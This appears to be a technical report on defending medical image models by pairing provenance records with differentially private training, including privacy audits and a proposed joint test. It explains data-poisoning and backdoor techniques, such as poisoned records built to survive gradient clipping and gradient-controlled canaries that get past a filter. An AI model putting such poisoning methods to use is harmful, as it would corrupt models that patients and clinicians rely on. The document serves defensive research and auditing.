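The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. A model's ε limits how much any record can leak, but records with small gradients leak less than that. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each record. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. In a set of face photographs, it was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group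 with the highest.

A good base model can also help here. In the X-ray study, models pretrained on chest X-rays with ordinary training had the best results under differential privacy for the worst-performing demographic group. The hospital group would still need to test each patient group at the ε it plans to use. The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found that most fairness studies tested only one privacy level, so published results are a poor guide to how the losses change with ε.

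### Engineering work for private training

Private training also takes skilled work. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library used for VaultGemma, notes that the parts of a private training program must fit together closely, while ordinary training libraries keep them separate. This makes the program harder to write correctly and to audit.

Settings that work for ordinary training can also work poorly for private training. To plan VaultGemma, Google trained smaller models with seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level, and with five lengths of training. The hospital group would need fewer trials, but each would add to the privacy loss unless it used public or synthetic data instead of patients' scans. Proving to outsiders that the training was private would take even more computation, especially with zero-knowledge proofs.

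### What provenance records would cost

The computing and storage for provenance records should be a minor expense. Suppose the hospital group has a million scans of 10 megabytes each, and its server can hash 500 megabytes a second. Hashing all 10 terabytes would take about five and a half hours, and so would checking every hash before a training run. The hashes would fill 32 megabytes, or about 64 if the group stored a complete hash tree. One signature covers a whole manifest, so monthly exports from ten clinics need ten signatures a month. These are rough estimates, not measurements, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the expense would be small compared with that of storing the scans.

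The group may lose more by rejecting data. Its clinics can document their own exports, but many web images have no reliable record of their origin. In the web-poisoning study described earlier, an exact-hash rule would have discarded about 62% of the images still online. That figure counts changed files rather than undocumented ones, so it gives only a rough idea of how much data a strict rule can discard.

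For the hospital group, both defences could make the model less accurate for patients with rare conditions. The group supplements its own data with web images of conditions that its clinics rarely see, so a strict rule on origin would remove mainly examples of those conditions. Private training would then make it harder for the model to learn from the few examples that remained. Before adopting both defences, the group should measure accuracy on rare conditions with both switched on, since separate tests would miss the combined effect.

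Staff time is harder to estimate. Someone at each clinic has to look after the signing key, and someone at the centre has to investigate failed checks, decide on exceptions and sign a new version whenever an engineer converts the model. The amount of work probably depends more on the number of suppliers and model versions than on the number of scans. A group with ten clinics and one base model could manage it far more easily than a company that collects data from millions of websites.

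### Who uses them

VaultGemma is a public example of a model released with a stated privacy guarantee, and anyone can download its parameters from Hugging Face or Kaggle. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has also used its library internally to adapt models with several billion parameters. De and colleagues list Apple among the public and private organisations that had adopted differential privacy by 2022, but some of these uses, such as census statistics, do not involve training a model.

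VaultGemma's technical report gives most of the settings needed to check the calculation of ε, including the unit of privacy, batch size, noise multiplier, number of steps and accounting method. However, neither the report nor the announcement includes a signed manifest that ties these settings to the released file, so someone who downloads the model cannot use these two documents to verify that the privacy claim applies to their copy.

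Better records could also help Google state the guarantee for whole documents. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, group privacy therefore allows an ε of up to 14 instead of 2. Long documents have the same problem because Google splits them into several sequences. With a record of which sequences came from which document, Google could count the sequences that contain each document, or make the whole document the unit.

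Records linking documents to their authors would make it possible to protect each person. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better where the link between data and users is clear, but VaultGemma's training data came from many sources with no such records. The hospital group could protect each patient, since its clinics know which patient each scan belongs to.

Signing is easier to adopt than private training because it does not change the model. A publisher can sign a model that it has already trained, for example in the OpenSSF format, but the signature helps only if users check it.

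### Official guidance and law

The 2025 guidance on AI data security from NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners recommends both defences but is not legally binding. ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors, highlights two of the guidance's steps against poisoning: verifying provenance while collecting data and checking the data's quality.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including how they collect it and where it comes from. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality.

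Provenance records would therefore help a provider comply with both articles. Differential privacy could be one of the measures under Article 15, but neither article names it. The articles also don't set a maximum ε, a minimum certified accuracy or a limit on how often a test attack may succeed. A provider has to argue that its protection is appropriate. A low ε could count against the provider if it made the model miss more diseases, because Article 15 also requires accuracy.

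These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The hospital group's X-ray model would probably count as a medical device, so the later date is more likely to apply.

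## How has the protection been tested?

A provider that has to argue that its protection is appropriate needs evidence that it works. For differential privacy, a privacy audit can provide this evidence. Testers attack the training procedure and calculate the smallest ε that could explain their success. This gives a lower bound on leakage to compare with the upper bound from the differential privacy proof.

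### From an attack to a lower bound

Suppose the hospital group claims that its training has ε = 2. An auditor who can run the training program could test the claim as follows:

1. Choose a canary, such as a healthy scan labelled "pneumonia".
2. Train a few hundred models with the canary and as many without it. Find the loss threshold that best separates the two sets, then discard these models.
3. Train 1,000 new models with the canary and 1,000 without it.
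4. Guess that the canary was present whenever a model's loss on it is below the threshold.
5. Calculate the true-positive rate (TPR) from the models trained with the canary and the false-positive rate (FPR) from the others.

Rearranging the earlier limit on membership tests, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

With 20% true positives, 1% false positives and a negligible δ, the result is ln(20), or about 3.0.

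That figure treats both rates as exact, but the auditor has only estimated them. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, point out that one lucky true positive and no false positives would give an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. At 95% confidence, the same observed rates give these bounds:

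| Models with the canary (and as many without) | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.8 |

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the formula to guesses that the canary was absent, using ln((TNR − δ)/FNR), and keeps the larger result. TNR is the share of models without the canary that the auditor guesses correctly, and FNR is the share of models with it that the auditor misses. In this example, the second formula gives only about 0.2, but it can give the larger result when an attack rarely misses the canary.

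With 1,000 models of each kind, the auditor can reject the group's claim of ε = 2. If the group had claimed ε = 4, the same result would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it. The guarantee covers every possible record and attack, and the auditor has tried only one of each, so a different canary might reveal more.

### Poisoned records as canaries

An audit's lower bound on ε depends on how strong the attack is, and early audits used weak attacks. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoned records as canaries instead. They inserted one, two, four or eight copies of a poisoned record and divided the resulting bound by the number of copies, as group privacy allows. Ma and colleagues had used group privacy to limit what a poisoner could do at a given ε, whereas this audit used the poisoner's success to work out how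 large ε must be at least.

An ordinary backdoor worked poorly as a canary because it relies on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Jagielski and colleagues instead looked for a direction in which the clean training data hardly vary and placed the poisoned record along it. Even a small effect in that direction stands out from the effects of the other records.

They trained small neural networks to tell T-shirts from trousers. These are their highest measured values across three clipping norms, at 99% confidence:

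| Proved ε | Measured, same starting parameters every time | Measured, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.79 |

On a dataset of shopping records, a proved ε of 4 gave a measured value of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference.

The value of 4.54 is the highest this audit could have measured, because with 500 models of each kind even a perfect attack gives no higher bound at 99% confidence. An audit of this size with a single canary therefore could not expose a false claim of ε = 5.

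The gap between proved and measured ε may exist because DP-SGD leaks less than its proof allows, or because the attack is too weak to find the leakage. Random starting parameters do seem to hide the canary, although they are not part of the proof. The hospital group would benefit little from this because it starts from a base model whose parameters the supplier already knows.

Stronger attacks later closed much of the gap between the proved ε and the measured ε. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose starting parameters that made the canary as easy as possible to detect. With a proved ε of 10 and access only to the final model, they measured an ε of 7.21 on 1,000 handwritten digits and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the full datasets, they measured 6.48 and 4.96.

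Those figures may be somewhat too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the best threshold using the same scores they used to calculate the bound. This makes lucky results look like leakage, which is why the auditor in the example above discards the first set of models. In one comparison with an earlier audit, the best valid method gave a bound 12% lower at a proved ε of 10 and 74% lower at a proved ε of 1.

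### Finding faulty programs

An audit is most useful when the measured ε is higher than the claimed one, because something must then be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training program whose developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a privacy guarantee about 30 times better than the best previous result. They created one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, then trained 100,000 models with it in the training data and 100,000 without it.

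The attack had a true-positive rate of 4.922% and a false-positive rate of 0.174%. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The program had divided by the batch size one extra time when calculating how much one record could change the gradient, so it added far too little noise. The team estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim.

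Auditors can also look inside the program. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on two neighbouring datasets with identical randomness and compared the intermediate values. If a value that should not depend on private data differed between the runs, the difference showed where the program leaked. They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations.

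One library cleaned the data but then calculated its result from the uncleaned version, so an extreme record could have an unlimited effect. Another used its privacy budget twice but counted it once. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, set its expected batch size from the exact number of training records, which is private under the add-or-remove definition. This leak matters mainly for small datasets.

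A zero-knowledge proof of training would not reveal such mistakes in the agreed program, because it shows only that the trainer ran that program. The hospital group therefore needs both checks if it wants outsiders to rely on its stated ε.

### Audits that need one training run

Training thousands of models is impractical when the models are large. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in one run instead. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses which canaries were included. The auditor can skip canaries whose scores are unclear.

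If δ is negligible, an ε-private procedure limits the auditor's chance of guessing each coin flip correctly to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the observed rate corresponds to ε = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence reduces this estimate to about 1.6. The auditor does not have to divide the estimate by the number of canaries, because each coin flip is independent.

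Steinke and colleagues used information from every training step to measure an ε of at least 1.8 for a CIFAR-10 model with a proved ε of 4. Adding the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains why one-run audits can miss serious leaks. A procedure that publishes one randomly chosen patient's record in full provides no privacy, but an auditor with thousands of canaries learns about only one of them. A procedure that publishes the whole dataset once in a million runs will almost certainly look safe in a single run. Canaries can also make one another harder to detect when the model combines their effects, which is the main difficulty in auditing DP-SGD this way.

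Audits work best when the auditor can see inside training. When the auditor sees every update to the model, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports estimates close to the proved ε from only two runs. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, need one run. At each step, they measure how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, and they add up the results. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between the curves gives the bound. Earlier one-run audits reduced each total to a yes-or-no guess, which lost information.

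On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, Agrawal and colleagues measured an ε of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. Their audit also caught faulty programs that the earlier methods missed. The audit assumes that the other records' gradients hardly overlap with the canary's direction, which Agrawal and colleagues checked by experiment. A customer who only queries the hospital group's service could not run this audit.

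Researchers are still studying which canaries to use for language models. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes canaries made from generated texts to which the model assigns moderately low probability, and from pairs of tokens that never otherwise appear together.

### Tests that mislead

Many evaluations still report average accuracy, although it can hide an attack that reliably identifies a few members. If half the records are members, an attack with a 60% true positive rate and a 40% false positive rate is right 60% of the time, but the audit formula gives an ε of only 0.4. An attack with a 1% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate is right only 50.5% of the time, but the formula gives an ε of 2.3.

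Salem and colleagues note that tests on randomly drawn records measure only the average risk. The hospital group can therefore learn little from such tests about the risk to its most unusual patients.

A test can also make a safe model look leaky if the members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of members that are books published before 2020 and non-members that are books published after 2023. An attacker can separate them by vocabulary and topic without using the model. The same could happen if the hospital group compared training scans from an old machine with newer scans from its replacement.

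An auditor can estimate how well someone could guess membership from the records alone, then count only what the model adds. This works on a finished model without new training, but it gives weak results when the records used in training look very different from those left out. Auditors who can influence training can avoid this problem by choosing at random which records to include. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the auditor randomly picks one record from each set of candidates to include in training, then checks how highly the model ranks it against the others.

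Weak poisoning makes defences look stronger than they are. When Jagielski and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise, an ordinary backdoor gave a measured ε of at most 0.11 on the clothing images. Their poisoned records designed to survive clipping gave 4.54, the highest value the audit could measure. Anyone who tried only the ordinary backdoor would have concluded that clipping alone was nearly enough. The language-model backdoor test described earlier may overstate protection for the same reason.

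Tests of provenance-based filters have a similar weakness. In the experiments by Baracaldo and colleagues, all the simulated devices had correct source labels, and none sent a mixture of good and poisoned data. Researchers could make the test more realistic by moving a growing share of the poisoned records to honest sources and measuring when the filter stops working.

### Has anyone tested the two defences together?

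As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested attacks against models trained with provenance checks alone, private training alone, both, and neither. The evidence for the combination comes from studies of one defence at a time and from a few that pair private training with another kind of filter.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the two defences together. It audits DP-SGD with and without a filter for unusual records. After each pass through the data, the filter removes the records with the largest gradients in each class. It doesn't use information about where records came from.

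This filter does not weaken the privacy guarantee, as many filters do. A record's score depends only on that record and on the model, which is already private. So if two datasets differ in one record, removing the same number of top-scoring records from each leaves them differing in at most one. The source filter described earlier does not have this property.

Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit. These are some of their results at a proved ε of 10:

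| Dataset and canary | Measured ε, no filter | Measured ε, with filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, canary designed to survive clipping | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Digits, canary designed to survive clipping | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Digits, mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

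A measured value of 0 means the audit found no leakage, though some may have gone undetected. The researchers also tried to design an image that would get past the filter, but the filter removed it well before training ended.

An attacker who could control gradients directly did much better. The attack used two groups of canaries whose effects cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the measured ε for the whole set from 4.43 to 27.26. The researchers could not reproduce this by changing images alone, so a clinic that only sends scans would struggle to do it, but a participant in federated learning might not.

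The filter also removed about 8% of the digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images to catch a single canary, so nearly all the discarded data was legitimate. On shopping records with a proven ε of 10, accuracy fell by almost five points. The main experiments measured leakage and accuracy but did not test whether a poisoner could still plant a backdoor.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a combination, DP-SGD with the removal of duplicates, and Li and colleagues attacked privacy noise combined with backdoor detection in federated learning. Both studies, described earlier, show that a second defence can create an opening for an attacker, but neither tested a filter based on signed records of origin.

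### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same model in four configurations: with neither defence, with provenance checks and source filtering only, with DP-SGD only, and with both. It would then run three attacks on each one:

| Attacker | Method | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Plants a backdoor using one or more clinics' data | How often the trigger produces the chosen diagnosis |
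| Membership attacker | Queries the model about particular patients | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, on the most vulnerable scans |
| Both | Adds mislabelled copies of a patient's scan, then queries the model | The same rate, compared with the attack without poisoning |

All three attackers should know which defences are in use and adapt to them. The researchers should also vary the quality of the provenance records, from perfect labels to records from stolen accounts and from clinics with both good and bad scans.

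For each configuration, they would measure accuracy on common and rare conditions separately, and the share of legitimate scans that the filter removed.

The auditors would need to insert their canaries before filtering. Otherwise they would measure only DP-SGD's leakage and miss any caused by the filter. They should also spread the canaries across clinics, because many mislabelled scans from one clinic could make the filter drop that clinic and all its canaries.

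Testing four configurations against three attackers gives 12 combinations. Training 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without for each combination would require 24,000 final models. One-run audits, repeated 20 times per combination, would require only 240. Half of those runs would use the source filter, which trains 11 test models per run for ten clinics, bringing the total to about 1,560 training runs. That is a lot for a large network but feasible for a small classifier on top of a fixed base model.

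The results would show whether the defences reinforce or obstruct each other. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time with neither defence, 40% with provenance checks alone and 30% with DP-SGD alone. If each defence cut the success rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the backdoor would work about 13% of the time with both. A result near 30% would mean provenance checks added almost nothing to DP-SGD, perhaps because both stop the same crude attacks. A result well below 13% would mean each defence makes the other more effective, perhaps because the checks leave too few poisoned scans to overcome clipping and noise.
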